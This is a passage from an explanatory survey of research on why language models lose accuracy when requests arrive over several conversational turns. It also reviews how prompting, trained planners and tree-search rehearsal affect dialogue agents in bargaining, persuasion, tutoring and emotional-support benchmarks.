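If the model can't gather scattered facts, repeating them should help. Laban and colleagues tested this in two ways. In RECAP, the user restates all the facts in one last message after the usual conversation. In SNOWBALL, the user restates all the facts given so far on every turn. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on the code, database, actions and mathematics tasks.

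| Model | Pieces over several turns | SNOWBALL | RECAP | All pieces in one list | Original request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 | 90.9 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 84.4 | 86.8 |

Spreading the request over several turns lowers GPT-4o's score from 93.0 to 59.1, a drop of 33.9 points. RECAP recovers 17.5 of those points (52%), and SNOWBALL recovers 6.2 (18%). For GPT-4o-mini, RECAP recovers 44% of the drop and SNOWBALL recovers 31%.

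RECAP is unrealistic because it requires identifying the last turn of the conversation. The simulation can do this because the simulated user has run out of pieces, but a program between a real user and the model can't tell whether the user is about to add something. The program could restate everything on every turn, as SNOWBALL does, but that helps much less. Some of RECAP's gain may also come from giving the model an extra attempt at a task where one correct answer is enough.

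GPT-4o scores 90.9 with the single list but only 76.6 with RECAP, even though RECAP's last message contains the same facts. That message gathers the facts in one place, so something other than scattered facts must account for most of the 14-point gap. The user's earlier messages only repeat what the last one contains, which leaves the model's own earlier replies as the explanation.

Another test of recall also showed little improvement. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, connected GPT-4o-mini to Mem0, a memory system that stores facts about the user and retrieves them when they seem relevant. The model's average score on the same four kinds of task rose only from 53.6% to 56.5%. Summarising the conversation instead raised it to 54.7%.

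### Does the model mislead itself?

A model reads the whole conversation before each reply, so a wrong guess from its second turn is still part of its input in the sixth. Deleting the model's replies and keeping the user's messages is the most direct way to test whether this does harm.

In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write its final answer at the last turn of each conversation twice, once with its earlier replies in place and once without them. A program checked the answers.

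| Task | Earlier replies kept | Earlier replies deleted | Whole request in one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 16.8% | 54.5% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics | 60.2% | 78.0% | 89.1% |
| Database | 38.2% | 43.2% | 61.2% |
| Code | 74.4% | 79.9% | 84.8% |

Deletion recovers more than half of the loss on actions and mathematics, but only about a fifth on database queries. These shares are rough because the last column comes from a separate test with different scoring. The gain on code is nine problems out of 164, which could be chance. The gain is largest on actions, where the model has to write calls to software tools. Zheng and colleagues point out that half-finished calls and guessed settings accumulate in these conversations.

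Deleting the model's replies leaves the user's facts spread over the same messages. So on mathematics and tool calls, the model can combine scattered facts fairly well when its own replies don't come between them. But the deletion also puts several user messages in a row, which looks much like a single list, and perhaps any text between them would have done the same harm as the model's replies.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) kept the alternating user and model turns but replaced each earlier model reply with a short placeholder and told the model that it had already answered that turn. Accuracy again partly recovered on 103 of the mathematics problems from Laban's study. When they read the conversations that improved, they found some cases where the model had originally invented a detail early and kept using it. In another case, faulty reasoning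 had led the model to conclude that the problem was impossible.

The same thing happens in ordinary use. In one real conversation, a user asked for code to plot data with a method called UMAP, then asked to use t-SNE instead. GPT-5.2 rewrote the code but kept a setting that it had chosen for UMAP and that doesn't work with t-SNE. Without its earlier code in the context, it didn't make this mistake.

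To estimate how common such errors are, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote in 150 real conversations. It found harmful carry-over from an earlier reply in 104 of them (14%), and 39% of the conversations had at least one such reply. Most often, GPT-5.2 kept using an earlier story, assumption or format even though the user had asked for something else.

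Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, such as passages from Wikipedia, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Every error in the three most common categories disappeared, which shows that these errors don't come from the length of the conversation alone. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the faulty reply leaves the model with nothing to carry over, so the result is almost guaranteed. Some of the errors would probably also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history. In one case it apologised for the unrelated text as if it had written it, which suggests that it treats any text in its turns as its own.

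Deleting the model's earlier replies doesn't always help, because users often refer to them. One user asked for citations and later wrote that the second one wasn't working. A model can't identify that citation without seeing its earlier list. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare replies written with and without the model's earlier replies in 350 real conversations. Across four models, deleting all earlier replies lowered quality somewhat, mainly on follow-up requests. About 36% of later user messages were new requests that made sense by themselves, and the models answered these about as well without their earlier replies. Deleting the user's earlier messages too made every model's answers much worse.

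The best compromise was to replace each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary. GPT-5 often judged the resulting answers better, and they were about a quarter shorter. The summary shows that the model has already answered a question but omits most of the details it could wrongly reuse. Deciding case by case what to keep is harder. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when the full history would lead to a better answer, but it was only moderately accurate.

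### Has the model misunderstood the user?

Liu and colleagues place the fault in the interaction between user and model instead of in the model's ability. They divide the model's task into working out what the user wants and then doing it. If $C$ is the conversation, $I$ a possible intention of the user and $R$ the model's reply, then

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C)$$

$P(I \mid C)$ is the probability that the model reads the conversation in a particular way, and $P(R \mid I)$ is the probability that it gives a particular reply given that reading. Suppose a model answers "three hours" and the user then mentions that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. The user may want a new calculation, or may be happy with the answer and just be chatting. To use invented numbers, if the model's arithmetic is as good as before and it solves 95% of the problems it understands, but it reads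 such messages correctly only 60% of the time, then it answers correctly 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of the time.

On this view, guessing early is a sensible response to training. Developers reward models for being helpful and often penalise evasive answers, so a model that lacks a detail fills in what a typical user would want. But people can mean different things by the same words, and the conversation may lack the details that would show which meaning is intended. Liu and colleagues argue that a larger model would only get better at guessing what the average user wants, so neither scale nor better training alone can close the gap. As evidence, they cite Laban's study, in which strong and weak models had similar relative losses in performance.

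This argument makes sense for users who leave something out, but not for these tests, where the user has said everything by the last turn. Models reach nearly full performance when given the same pieces as a plain list, so missing information can't explain the wrong final answers. The model could still misread information it has, as in the melting snowballs example. The simulated user makes this easy because it rarely objects to a wrong answer.

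Liu and colleagues' fix is to put a second language model, the Mediator, between the user and the assistant. The Mediator rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request, and the assistant answers only that request. Another model derives a few general rules for the Mediator by comparing failed conversations with the full versions of the same tasks. Five examples of each kind of task are enough. One rule is that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution is not satisfied with it.

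| Model | Over several turns | With the Mediator | Whole request in one message | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.5% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 60.8% | 81.9% | 94.7% | 62% |

(The paper gives 92.7% as GPT-5.2's average for the whole request, but its four task scores average 91.1%.)

The gains are large, but it is unclear how much of them comes from understanding the user better. One set of rules produced by Liu and colleagues' system requires the Mediator first to collect all the numbers and details the user has given, ignoring the AI's replies, and then to put them in a sensible order with the question at the end. So the Mediator removes the model's earlier words and gathers the scattered facts in one place, as well as interpreting what the user meant, and the experiment doesn't separate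 these effects.

A comparison with Laban's results suggests that interpretation contributes little here. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% when it got the pieces as a plain, uninterpreted list, but only 73.9% with the Mediator. The tests differed slightly, since Liu and colleagues rearranged the pieces into a more natural order and set aside some tasks for the examples. Still, a good interpreter should at least match a list of the user's own statements. Interpretation may matter more with real users, who are vaguer than the simulated one.

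### Can the model teach itself to do better?

The remaining explanation is habit. Developers train models largely on single replies, so a model may be able to solve a task in conversation but have no practice doing so. If so, it can learn by imitating how it behaves when it gets the whole task in one message, without needing a better model as a teacher. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, so this is called *self-distillation* because both are the same model.

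Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, do this in two stages. They first train the model on example conversations in which it waits, or asks for a missing detail, until it knows enough to answer. In the second stage, one copy of the model, the student, goes through a conversation and writes its own replies along the way. The original model, the teacher, gets all the pieces as a list in one message and writes an answer. Both then go through that answer token by token and calculate how likely each possible next token is. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities come closer to the teacher's. It minimises

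$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{JS}}\left(p_t^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{student}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero if they are identical.

Suppose the answer to the snowball problem begins "The pile grows by". The teacher, which has just been given the facts about the melting, assigns "12" a probability of 90%. The student has been given the same facts, but it wrote earlier that the pile grows by 20 an hour, and it still assigns "20" a probability of 60%. (These probabilities are also invented.) The training step makes the student more likely to write "12" and less likely to write "20" in that conversation. The teacher has no information that the student lacks, so the student can only learn to use what it has already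 been given.

The method worked well on school mathematics problems in all five of the models that Chen, Wu and Leskovec tested.

| Model | Conversation, before training | Conversation, after training | Single list, before training | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.2% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9% | 78.7% | 85.0% | 76% |
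| OLMo-2-13B | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82.2% | 82% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 61.2% | 82.4% | 89.4% | 75% |

The training lowered the smallest model's score on the single list from 60.2% to 52.6%, but the larger models kept most of their single-message performance. It also helped with database queries and tool calls after a short extra round of training on final answers in the right format. On database queries, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 31.4% to 62.0%, close to the 65.4% it scored on the list before training.

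These results contradict the claim that better training alone can't close the gap, at least when the user eventually says everything. They also show that the models already had the necessary ability, since they learned their final answers only from themselves. The evidence is limited to small models, about 100 test problems per task and a cooperative simulated user. In a preliminary test, the trained Llama-3.1-8B did about as well with a user who stated false values and later corrected them as it did with the usual user.

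But success in training doesn't prove that habit was the cause. The student might have learned to wait, to ignore its earlier guesses, or to gather the user's facts more carefully. Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained Llama-3.1-8B with parts of the method left out. Teaching the student to wait and ask raised its score from 44.7% to 55.6%, while the full method raised it to 71.7%, so answering too early explains less than half of the improvement. When the student practised on conversations with ready-made waiting replies instead of its own, it reached only 60.0%. Apparently it had to practise giving a good final answer after replies like its own.

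Zheng and colleagues based their training method on the idea that a model's own earlier replies mislead it. While the student writes a reply in the middle of the conversation, the teacher sees the user's messages so far but none of the model's earlier replies. For the final answer, the teacher sees all the user's messages together with the complete request. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on the four tasks in their deletion test from 52.8% to 66.1%, closing half the gap to the 79.3% score for the whole request in one message. Without the training on mid-conversation replies, the score was 61.6%, so about a third of the gain came from better replies before the final answer.

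With direct scoring, the trained model also got 79.9% right on mathematics, about the same as the 78.0% the untrained model got with its earlier replies deleted. We would expect this if the trained model had learned to rely less on its earlier replies, but similar scores can't prove that it did.

Self-distillation works less well when the user has suggested something and then dropped it. In the Intent-Eval study, Chen and colleagues gave the teacher the task as it stood after the user's decision. Across four open models, this raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 51.1%. Accuracy rose by 13 points when the user simply stated the task, but by only 7, to 38.6%, when the user had dropped a suggestion. On mathematics problems with a dropped suggestion, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 37.9% to 23.3%.

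All these methods need a complete request to show the teacher. The experiments have one because the researchers started with a complete problem and split it into parts. But a user who hasn't mentioned that they dread long contracts hasn't written a complete request. To train the caller this way, researchers would need a simulated user whose hidden worries they can show to the teacher.

### How the explanations fit together

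Difficulty combining scattered facts has the least support as a general explanation for why models fail. If that were the main problem, deleting a model's own replies while leaving the facts scattered shouldn't help so much on mathematics and tool calls. The difficulty may still explain part of the loss on database queries, where deletion helped little.

The explanation with the best direct support is that the model's own words mislead it, because the deletion experiments change only those words. However, the clearest numbers come from one small model. For stronger models such as GPT-5.2, the evidence is mostly judgments by other language models and individual examples. This explanation also can't account for every error. A rejected suggestion lowers accuracy even when the whole task arrives in a single message, before the model has written anything, so in that case the user's words must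 be misleading it.

The claim that no amount of training can make up for what users leave out may be true of real conversations, but it doesn't explain these experiments. The weaker claim, that models misinterpret the purpose of a new message, fits the evidence but is hard to separate from the effect of the model's own earlier words. A model that treats the melting snowballs as an aside does so partly because its answer of three hours is still in the conversation. To test the two explanations separately, researchers could leave the wrong answer in the conversation and have the user say plainly that it is wrong. A complete recovery in accuracy would mean the model had misunderstood the user, while continued low accuracy would mean the old answer does harm even after the user has clearly rejected it.

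Habit is compatible with both because it concerns an earlier step: it explains why a model answers before it knows enough, while the effect of the model's own words explains why the mistake persists. The causes also seem to overlap. For GPT-4o-mini, RECAP recovers 44% of the gap and the Mediator recovers 61%. These add up to more than the whole gap, so the two repairs must partly fix the same thing.

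## How far can prompting take a model that must lead?

The repairs in the previous section help a model use what the user has already said. A model that leads a conversation must also decide what to do next, and changing its instructions is the cheapest way to influence that decision. Developers often have no other option, because many companies sell access to their models without letting customers change the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Retraining a large model is also expensive, even for developers who can do it. Researchers call a model *frozen* if its weights stay fixed.

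A frozen model can still follow a procedure before each reply. Developers can also rewrite its instructions after watching it fail, or have it test several replies on a simulated user before sending one.

### Choosing a move before writing the reply

Suppose the caller has described the service and the user says "I'll think about it" without mentioning that they dread another two-year contract. In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) adapted several published prompting methods to bargaining, emotional support and tutoring, and four of these methods would also suit this call.

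*Proactive* prompting splits each turn into two requests. In the first, the model receives the conversation and a list of strategies, such as "ask a question" or "propose a counter price", and must answer only with one of them. In the second, it writes a reply that follows the strategy it chose.

*MI-Prompt* (for "mixed-initiative") improves the second step by replacing the short label, which something else has to choose, with a full instruction. For example, "propose a counter price" becomes "Please propose a new price or a new price range."

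*ProCoT* has the model write a short analysis before it chooses a strategy. "CoT" stands for "chain of thought", the practice of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. In bargaining, the model summarizes where the negotiation stands and what the buyer hopes to pay, then names a strategy.

*Ask-an-Expert* uses a second model instead of a list. The second model plays an expert and answers three questions: how the other person felt, why they felt that way, and what the speaker should do. The first model then follows the advice.

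The table shows what each method might produce on the phone call. The wording is invented, but the steps follow the prompts that Deng and colleagues published.

| Method | What the model writes first | What the user then hears |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reply | Nothing | "Of course! Remember, you'd save $10 a month." |
| Proactive | "Ask a question." | "Sure. Which provider are you with now?" |
| Proactive with MI-Prompt | "Ask a question", which becomes "Please ask what worries the customer about switching" | "Sure. Is there anything about switching that worries you?" |
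| ProCoT | "The customer is interested but hasn't committed or said why. The best strategy is to ask a question." | "Sure. What would you need to know before deciding?" |
| Ask-an-Expert | "The customer is hesitant. The price may seem high. The caller should offer a discount." | "I understand. What if I took 10% off?" |

All four methods make the model consider its next move, but each can go wrong. The label "ask a question" doesn't specify which question, so the model may ask about the user's current provider, which has nothing to do with the problem. The expert has to explain the user's hesitation from a transcript that doesn't contain the reason, so it guesses a common one. None of the methods works out where each move would lead, so the model picks whatever seems appropriate now. Deng and colleagues criticise such methods for planning only the next turn.

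Deng and colleagues show how the methods handled one sale, a used mattress listed at $150 for which the buyer hoped to pay $135. GPT-3.5 played both sides. With no added method, the buyer named its full budget in its first offer, repeated it, and then exchanged good wishes with the seller without reaching a deal. The expert advised the buyer to accept $145. With ProCoT, the buyer got the mattress for $138. The buyer's first chosen strategy was to ask about the product, but its reply asked for a price of $135, so choosing a strategy doesn't fully control the reply.

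### Do these prompts help a recent model?

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues tested the four methods with GPT-5.5 on 100 cases from each of the three standard tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user and judged the result. All scores range from 0 to 1.

| Method | Emotional support | Persuasion | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reply | .601 | .450 | .484 |
| Proactive | .592 | .430 | .457 |
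| ProCoT | .615 | .440 | .435 |
| Ask-an-Expert | .632 | .420 | .433 |
| MI-Prompt | .473 | .400 | .456 |

Most of these differences could be chance. The persuasion score is a plain success rate, so its standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{100}} \approx 0.05$$

The difference between two such rates from separate samples has a standard error of about seven points. The largest gap in the persuasion column is five points, so the column contains no evidence that any prompt helps or harms. Comparing the methods case by case might reveal smaller effects, but the paper doesn't do this for these scores.

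The bargaining score is an average of graded results, which makes its error harder to calculate. With plain replies, a third of the negotiations ended without a deal and scored zero, and the rest averaged about .73. Even if every deal had scored exactly .73, the standard error would be .035 for the average and about .05 for the difference between two methods. ProCoT and Ask-an-Expert score below plain replies by about .05, which is too little to show that either method lowers the score.

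For emotional support, the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between cases. MI-Prompt's drop of .128 is probably real, because the standard error of the difference between two average scores can't exceed .07 and is probably much smaller. The gains from ProCoT (.014) and Ask-an-Expert (.031) are too small to treat as reliable.

In emotional support, the prompts changed the model's behaviour more than the total scores show, because gains on one measure largely cancelled out losses on another. With Ask-an-Expert, the feasibility of the user's plan for action rose from 2.63 to 3.09 out of 4, while emotional improvement fell from 2.18 to 1.96. This makes sense because the method's last question is what the therapist should do. ProCoT had the opposite effect, raising emotional improvement to 2.49 and lowering feasibility to 2.43.

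Human judgments support the same conclusion, but only indirectly, because every comparison was against a model that Ma and colleagues had trained. Five graduate students compared conversations without knowing which system had produced them. In emotional support, they preferred the trained model's comforting to plain GPT-5.5's by 29 points (wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons), but to ProCoT's by only 13. In bargaining, they found the trained model more persuasive than plain GPT-5.5 by 15 points and than ProCoT by 31. This suggests that ProCoT makes GPT-5.5 better at comforting but less persuasive in bargaining. Each margin is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction.

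The persuasion test may also not be sensitive enough to detect a good prompt. Qwen3-14B, a far smaller model, persuaded 39% of the simulated users with plain replies, while GPT-5.5 persuaded 40% to 45%, depending on the method. Perhaps many of these users would refuse any argument. The bargaining test does distinguish the two models (.353 against .484), and there too no prompt raised GPT-5.5's score. But Ma and colleagues don't report the exact prompts or whether GPT-5.5 reasoned before replying. If it did, an instruction to analyse the conversation first would add little.

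### Why did an older model gain more?

Three years earlier, prompts had made a clear difference in bargaining. The table shows Deng and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5 in conversations of at most eight turns. In the tutoring task, a simulated student has to translate an English phrase into Italian.

| Method | Bargaining: buyer's average share | Emotional support: success | Tutoring: success |
|---|---|---|---|
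| Plain reply | .159 | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Proactive | .249 | 75.4% | 53.1% |
| ProCoT | .249 | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| ProCoT with MI-Prompt | .306 | 77.7% | 52.2% |
| Ask-an-Expert | .261 | 80.0% | 65.5% |
| PPDPP | .338 | 84.6% | 84.1% |

In 188 cases, proactive prompting raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 38% to 56%, a far larger increase than chance would produce. In emotional support, the prompts made no clear difference. In tutoring, choosing from a list of strategies lowered success by 14 to 17 points. Deng and colleagues observed that tutors using these methods got stuck in a wrong decision and failed to change course.

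PPDPP, a method from Deng and colleagues, attaches a small trainable planner to the frozen model. The planner, a 2019 language model called RoBERTa, reads the conversation and picks a strategy. A fixed table turns the strategy into an instruction, and GPT-3.5 writes the reply. The planner first learns to copy the strategies of human speakers. It then trains in 1,000 simulated conversations, in which GPT-3.5 plays both sides and judges progress. The planner receives a small penalty for each turn that doesn't reach the goal, and it becomes more likely to pick strategies that appeared in conversations that went well.

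Practice mattered more than copying humans. A planner that had only copied humans scored .228 in bargaining and 73.1% in emotional support, and practice raised these scores to .338 and 84.6%. Skipping the copying stage made almost no difference. This supports the idea that ordinary prompts do poorly because they aren't based on seeing how conversations end.

But this advantage disappeared with GPT-5.5, where PPDPP scored .585 in emotional support, .430 in persuasion and .489 in bargaining, about the same as plain replies. In DialogXpert, a language model suggests several strategies and a small network trained on outcomes picks the one with the highest predicted value. This method did no better (.603, .450 and .473).

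GPT-5.5 may already do most of what GPT-3.5 did only when the planner prompted it. Prompts to refuse can help a buyer that reveals its budget in its first offer more than they can help a better negotiator. That can't be the whole explanation, because PPDPP didn't clearly help the weaker Qwen3-14B either (.540, .350 and .375, against .539, .390 and .353 for plain replies). The two studies also used different simulated users and judges, and the later one allowed up to 30 turns. The 2023 study tested the planner with the same simulated user and judge it had trained with, which may have raised its scores.

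A list of strategies also limits what a planner can express. PPDPP can tell the model to ask a question but can't specify a topic, such as contracts. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to choose both the strategy and the wording, which let it match the best GPT-5.5 results (.624, .460 and .491).

### Instructions that improve with experience

A fixed prompt stays the same however many calls fail. The best evidence that prompting can do more comes from Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*. Their method, Reinforced Prompt Optimisation, borrows ideas from reinforcement learning but changes only the text of the instructions. One round works as follows:

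1. The assistant holds ten conversations with simulated users under its current instructions.
2. A second model goes through each conversation turn by turn. It predicts how the user will feel about each reply, notes whether the task is in progress, finished or failed, and suggests an improvement.
3. It summarises these notes, first for each conversation and then for all ten.
4. A third model reads the current instructions and the summary, together with those from earlier rounds, and writes two new versions.
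5. The assistant tries both versions in further conversations, and the better one becomes its new instructions.

In one conversation, a user asked for a train on Tuesday, but the assistant searched for Sunday and found nothing. The notes identified the turn where this happened and included advice to update the day. Feedback given only at the end might show just that the booking failed.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on the database task from Laban's study, in which the user reveals a request piece by piece. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

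| Model | Original instructions | Optimised instructions | Whole request in one message | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 52.8 | 89.3 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.4 | 60.7 | 84.1 | 28% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20.6 | 38.3 | 72.9 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.8 | 40.2 | 74.8 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4 | 46.7 | 50.5 | 86% |

The average rose from 33.3 to 47.7, or 43%. The paper reports 54% because it averages the five models' relative gains. The smallest model gained the most and overtook the larger model in its family, Llama 3.1 70B, so its old instructions must have been limiting its performance. For the other four models, 66% to 80% of the gap remained.

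The second test used an assistant built on GPT-4o mini that finds and books hotels, restaurants and trains. Its success rate rose from 42.0% to 61.9%, averaged over five choices of model to write the feedback and new instructions. Most of the gain came from revising the instructions at all, since an older method that also rewrites prompts after failures reached 55.2%. Giving feedback on every turn instead of once at the end added about one point (57.5% against 56.5%), and showing the model earlier versions of the instructions when it rewrote them added another four.

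The original instructions already told the assistant not to guess and to ask when a request was ambiguous. The optimised instructions were much more specific, telling it to update every detail after each turn, offer the closest alternative when nothing matched, and check that it had met all the user's goals before ending the conversation. Offering alternatives is a modest form of steering, but these users already want a table or a train, so the results don't show whether better instructions would help with someone reluctant to buy.

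The model that wrote the feedback also had information that a real assistant lacks. It could read the simulated user's goal and the assistant's searches, and the method worked less well without them. Developers can get this information in a simulation, and the finished instructions don't require it. Improving a prompt from recordings of real calls would be harder when nobody learns why the customer said no.

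Lin and colleagues also tried the method on medical questions in Chinese, with feedback from a human expert. In general medicine, expert judges preferred the optimised GPT-4o mini to HuatuoGPT-II, a smaller model trained on medical data, in 86.7% of comparisons. In traditional Chinese medicine, the preference rate dropped by 41%. Lin and colleagues conclude that a prompt can draw out skills a model already has but cannot easily teach it a subject that was rare in its training data. The drop fits this conclusion, but it could mean that HuatuoGPT-II is stronger in traditional Chinese medicine.

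### Rehearsing the conversation

Instead of relying on general advice, a system can test its options on the conversation at hand. GDP-Zero, a method from 2023, does this with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which game-playing programs use to choose moves in Go. The "tree" consists of possible continuations of the conversation, which branch wherever the system could make a different move. The search repeats four steps:

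1. *Selection*: starting from the present conversation, follow the moves that look most worth trying until reaching a point that the search hasn't explored.
2. *Expansion*: add the possible next moves at that point, such as asking, pitching or reassuring.
3. *Evaluation*: have one model write the reply, a second play the user and a third judge how close the conversation is to its goal.
4. *Backpropagation*: use the score to update the average for every move that led there.

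The search must decide whether to keep trying moves that have done well or give neglected ones another chance. A common rule, which Chen and colleagues use in SCOPE, picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \lambda \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the move's average result so far, $N(s)$ is how many times the search has visited this point, $N(s,a)$ is how many times it has tried the move there, and $\lambda$ sets how much it explores. Suppose the caller has rehearsed a pitch six times and got two acceptances, and has rehearsed a question twice and got none. With $\lambda = 1$, the pitch scores 0.33 + 0.59 = 0.92 and the question scores 0 + 1.02 = 1.02. The search tries the question again because two failures are too few to rule it out.

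*Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024; not the He and colleagues who built the bargaining bot) combines this kind of search with a small trained planner like PPDPP's. The planner gives each strategy a probability. If the top two are far apart, say 70% and 15%, the system uses the planner's top choice, but if they are close, say 40% and 35%, it starts a search. The search also uses the planner's probabilities to decide which moves to try first, whereas GDP-Zero gets such probabilities by repeatedly prompting a large language model.

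With GPT-3.5 writing the replies, the results were as follows.

| Method | Emotional support: success | Tutoring: success | Bargaining: deals | Bargaining: buyer's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reply | 76.9% | 69.0% | 38.3% | .159 |
| Trained planner only | 90.0% | 94.7% | 74.5% | .411 |
| Search at every turn | 99.2% | 97.4% | 97.3% | .273 |

The search closed almost every deal, but often on poor terms. A failed negotiation counts as zero, so dividing the average share by the deal rate gives the average share in completed deals, which is .55 with the planner, .41 with plain replies and only .28 with the search. He and colleagues suggest that the search compromises too readily because it ends the conversation as soon as the benefit passes a set threshold. A search optimizes the goal its designers set, so a badly chosen goal leads to bad deals.

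The 99.2% figure for emotional support is even less convincing. The conversations averaged about two turns, and He and colleagues admit that nobody could solve a patient's problem that quickly. They found that the judge sometimes misread the patient's state and ended the treatment too early. GPT-3.5 also played the user in both the rehearsals and the test, apparently with its randomness turned off. The search may therefore have predicted the simulated user's replies almost exactly, which no system can do with a real person.

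In tutoring, the search also depended heavily on the trained planner. When an ordinary language model supplied the initial probabilities instead, as in GDP-Zero, success fell from 97.4% to 75.2%, which was not clearly better than plain replies. With only ten rehearsals per decision, a search needs initial probabilities that already favor the moves worth trying.

### What can a rehearsal predict?

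Ten rehearsals are too few to compare two openings reliably, even if the simulated user is perfectly realistic. In the caller example, a pitch succeeds 20% of the time and a question succeeds 50% of the time. If the caller rehearses each opening five times to the end of the call, the question comes out ahead only 76% of the time. The two openings tie 16% of the time, and the pitch comes out ahead 8% of the time. More rehearsals would reduce these errors.

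More rehearsals would not correct a bad simulation. Suppose the simulated users are too agreeable and accept 60% of pitches, but only 55% of offers that follow a question. The search will then favour the pitch, and more rehearsals will only make that result more certain. Ma and colleagues note that earlier researchers found that some simulated users accepted too much and others kept refusing.

The search doesn't require information about this particular user's worry, though. If its simulated users have the four worries from the example in realistic proportions, and reveal them when the caller asks, the search can show that asking helps on average. But the instructions for simulated users often contain very little detail. Deng and colleagues gave their simulated seller a product description and a target price, and told it to reply in one short sentence. A simulated customer with so little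 background would have no worry about an old contract to reveal, so the search would rate asking about worries as useless.

Rehearsals are also slow. He and colleagues count three model calls for a normal turn in their simulation and up to 30 for a turn with search. Chen and colleagues cite a figure of 740 seconds of search per turn for GDP-Zero to plan reasonably well, which is too long for a phone call.

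SCOPE avoids most of this cost because it doesn't write out the imagined conversations. It represents each conversation as an *embedding*, a long list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings have similar values. If $f$ is the program that produces these lists, $s$ the conversation so far and $a$ a possible reply, then SCOPE represents the reply by the change it makes:

$$\tilde{a} = f(s + a) - f(s)$$

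Before SCOPE is used, small networks learn from old chat logs how the numbers tend to change when the model speaks and the user responds. Their predictions are partly random because users respond differently. Another network estimates how good each point in this space is. In a live conversation, the language model proposes a few replies, SCOPE converts them into numbers, and the tree search explores possible continuations using only the small networks. SCOPE then gives the user the reply with the highest predicted value.

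Chen and colleagues tested SCOPE in five-turn conversations from 100 different openings, with a language model as the user. SCOPE did better after one second of planning than ordinary tree search did after 70 seconds. Looking more than four turns ahead helped little more. With only a few seconds to plan, ordinary tree search tended to do worse than picking the reply with the best immediate result.

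In these tests, SCOPE was used to get longer messages from the user or to keep the conversation harmless, and a program can score both. To use it for sales calls, developers would need many recorded calls with known outcomes. They would also need embeddings that distinguish a customer who fears a contract from one who thinks the price is too high. Chen and colleagues took their embeddings from a safety classifier, which probably doesn't capture that difference.

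Chen and colleagues found that a network's accuracy in predicting the next step of a conversation was a poor guide to how well SCOPE performed with it. A planner only has to rank the available replies correctly. It could be wrong about everything in a user's next sentence and still choose well, as long as it correctly predicts that asking a question will lead to more sales than pitching.

### Why don't better instructions achieve more?

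Prompting may fall short because a prompt contains no lessons from past successes and failures. Results with older models support this. PPDPP's planner improved with practice, and Lin's assistants improved when another model rewrote their instructions after failures. But PPDPP and DialogXpert both learn from outcomes, and neither improved on GPT-5.5's plain replies. Learning can help only as far as the trained component can influence the conversation, and a label such as "ask a question" may do little to improve a strong model's replies.

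Deng and colleagues argue instead that a prompted model can plan only as well as its frozen weights allow. Ask-an-Expert provides some evidence for this. It lowered Qwen3-14B's emotional support score from .539 to .407 but slightly raised GPT-5.5's, as one would expect if a weak model gives itself bad advice. However, a model's plain replies can fall well short of that limit. Optimised instructions doubled Llama 3.1 8B's database score without changing its weights. The weights do limit planning, but we can't tell from this explanation how much a prompted model could still improve.

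The remaining explanation is that no prompt contains what the user hasn't said. The results fit this explanation, since optimised instructions clearly helped in the database and booking tasks, where users supply the details they have, but no prompt clearly helped GPT-5.5 persuade a reluctant donor. This is weak evidence, though, because the persuasion test hardly distinguished strong models from weak ones. A direct test would compare models that know the user's hidden reasons with models that don't, and none of these experiments did that.

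A prompt can at least tell the model to ask for information it lacks. In the caller example, adding "Ask what worries the customer before you pitch" would raise the success rate from 20% to 50%. That instruction is easy to write because we already know what the caller is missing. Someone writing a general prompt can't assume that a question is always the best move. When Ma and colleagues trained their model on the outcomes of conversations, it spent more of its turns seeking or exchanging information when bargaining (19.8%, up from 14.2%), but asked fewer questions in emotional support. Adding "ask more questions" to the prompt for both tasks would have been a mistake for emotional support, at least by the standards of that simulated user and judge.

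## What does training on checkable answers teach a model about conversation?

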